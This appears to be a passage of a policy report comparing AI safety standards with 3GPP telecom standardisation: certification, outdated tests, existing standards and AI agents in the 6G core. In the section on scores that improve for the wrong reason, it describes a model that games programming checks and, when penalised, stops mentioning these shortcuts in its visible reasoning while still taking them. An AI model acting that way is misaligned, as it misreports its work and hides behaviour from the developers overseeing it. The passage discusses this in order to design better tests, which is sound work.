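Operators act as gatekeepers for phones because they can refuse to sell one without a certificate. Most AI developers sell directly to users, so a law would probably have to make certification a condition of sale. *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the consortium's EU programme could result in mandatory technical audits before companies deploy highly capable models in the EU. Certificates already exist for narrower products. TTA began certifying AI for manufacturing in August 2026, with checks that run from data preparation to the system's operation, according to *TTA, 제조 특화 AX 인증 서비스 시행* (홍, 2026).

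A certificate that buyers can withdraw works only while the developer controls the model. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, it can't recall the copies.

### Tests that go out of date

When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. Models' scores on new tests have often risen from low to high within a year or two. RAN4, by comparison, was still choosing the numbers for its beam prediction test in February 2026, more than two years after 3GPP's study of AI in the radio link came under change control.

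Suppose a committee had decided in March 2026 to require extra safeguards for any model scoring above 50% on ARC-AGI-3. By the time it published the standard, every leading model might have exceeded that score. That might be acceptable, because the rule would still require safeguards for all of them. But the test would no longer separate the more dangerous models from the rest, and the committee would need a harder test for any stricter rule.

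Safety tests can go out of date even if models don't improve, because developers train on similar questions and attackers invent new methods.

A committee could deal with this by writing a standard that specifies how testers choose, run and score a set of questions, and having a smaller expert group replace the set every few months. 3GPP already works somewhat like this, since its plenaries can amend a test specification every quarter without waiting for the next release. Testers could run some old questions alongside the new ones to keep scores comparable.

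EU law would make it awkward to issue a new set of test questions every quarter. The Commission took three months to cite the quality management standard after its adoption, and at that pace each set would be out of date almost as soon as the Commission cited it. The Commission could instead cite the procedure alone, but it would then give legal force to tests it had not reviewed.

Testers can also keep the questions secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on them, but secrecy hid the flaw in the GPRS cipher for years. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method from the start and the questions once testers retire them, so that outsiders could look for poor ones. Secret sets also tend to be small because good questions are expensive to write. If a model passes all 500 questions in a set, the tester can be 95% confident only that it fails on fewer than about 0.6% of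 similar requests.

### Scores that improve for the wrong reason

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever this reasoning mentions a shortcut, such as making a program pass its checks without fixing the fault. The model may learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it may only learn to stop mentioning them. For example, it might take 30 shortcuts in 100 tasks both before and after the penalty, but mention 20 of them before and only 5 after. Mentions would fall by 75% with no improvement in its behaviour.

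A standard that scored models by how often their reasoning mentioned a shortcut would count this as a large improvement, although developers could now see less of what the model was doing. 3GPP's score for compressed channel reports is much harder to game this way. The laboratory knows the true channel, so an encoder can raise its score only by helping the decoder reproduce that channel more closely.

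Testers can detect some shortcuts by measuring a model's results instead of its reasoning. They could give the model a programming task with some visible checks and some hidden ones. If its program passes the visible checks only because it contains their expected answers, it will fail the hidden ones. The tester can count that as a shortcut regardless of what reasoning the model wrote. This works well for programming, but there are no equivalent hidden checks for most of the advice people ask chatbots for.

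Another remedy is to regulate training. Some researchers advise developers not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and a standard could require this, or at least require developers to disclose any such penalty. RAN4 declined to write requirements for training, and could defend this because a laboratory can measure a radio model's output against the truth. For a general-purpose model, whether a score means anything depends partly on how the company trained the model. An AI standard would therefore probably need some rules on training, and an auditor with access to the training records to enforce them.

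A reporting standard would be easier to agree on. Developers would have to state the model version with every published score, along with the software around the model, the number of attempts, who ran the test, and whether training had used the test questions or the measure itself. Readers could then tell when a high score depended on software adapted for the test. The standard would not set a minimum level of safety, but another laboratory could use the report to repeat the test, which is necessary before anyone can set a sensible pass mark.

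### What existing standards require

Current AI standards mostly apply to parts of the problem that are easier to check.

| Effort | What it covers | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages its AI work | Records, responsibilities and procedures |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Cybersecurity of AI models and systems, from design to disposal | Some protections directly, others through records |
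| NIST's work on agents | Research and voluntary guidance on security, identity and protocols | Identity and permissions, where a specification exists |
| MCP and A2A | Messages between agents, tools and data | Whether two products exchange valid messages |

ISO/IEC 42001 is the furthest from a product test. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate, which is evidence that the company has a system for managing risks. An auditor can award the certificate without testing how often a model gives dangerous answers.

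ETSI EN 304 223 is more specific, with 13 principles that include protecting models and data from tampering, securing the supply chain and monitoring systems in use. For example, a tester could try to access a model's parameters without permission and report whether the attempt succeeded. The standard requires developers to test the security of their systems before release, but it only recommends using independent testers and sets no general pass mark. Because it concerns security, a model could meet it fully and still mislead its users.

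In early 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Identity is a sensible subject for standards because it is the area where agents come closest to meeting 3GPP's conditions. NIST can't require anyone to use the results, so their effect will depend on buyers and regulators.

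### AI agents in the 6G core

3GPP is trying to standardise AI agents in the 6G core network. A draft from SA2, its architecture group, requires AI in the 6G architecture to be "multi-vendor interoperable, reliable and sustainable". In the draft, 3GPP also assumes that operators can decide whether to deploy AI and which kind.

The members have not agreed on a design. In October 2025 a group including Huawei, China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, NEC and Oracle brought 3GPP's *AI for 6G architecture* (2025) to a meeting in Wuhan to try to merge many companies' proposals. By February 2026, the delegate editing the proposals had grouped them into a five-layer "Agentic Core Framework", and a later revision set out at least six variants. In the second quarter of 2026, a protocol group began studying how AI functions should exchange messages, before SA2 had settled what those functions would be. In October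 SA2 had still not chosen where to put AI in the core. The list of sponsors in Wuhan suggests the dispute is not simply between China and the West.

The disagreement is about where agents belong and how they communicate. 3GPP has no plan to specify how an agent should reason. In its account of a February 2025 conference, 3GPP says that it does not standardise AI models and that 6G specifications may be less "watertight", to leave room for methods that learn from data. Looser specifications would let companies improve their products faster, but laboratories would have less to test.

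The 6G core is still a good place to test requirements for agents. Suppose an operator tells one vendor's agent to keep video calls smooth at a stadium, and the agent sends a request to another vendor's equipment to move capacity there. 3GPP could specify the request, the agent's credentials, the record it must keep and a command that reverses the change. A laboratory could send a request with a false credential and check that the equipment rejects it, much as it tests the part of the core that registers phones. The operator could then compare dropped calls with and without the agent. ABI Research advises operators to require audit trails and a human override from their vendors whichever design is adopted, so there would be demand for these features.

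An operator also needs a network that works without the agents. Omdia's *AI Native 6G System Architecture* (2026) expects 3GPP to reuse the 5G core's basic framework, which should make this easier. But it also expects 6G to have AI built into every layer, whereas 5G adds it on top. After running such a network for years, operators may no longer know whether it works without AI. 3GPP could guard against this with a conformance test that switches off every AI function and checks that the network still carries calls and data at a specified minimum level.
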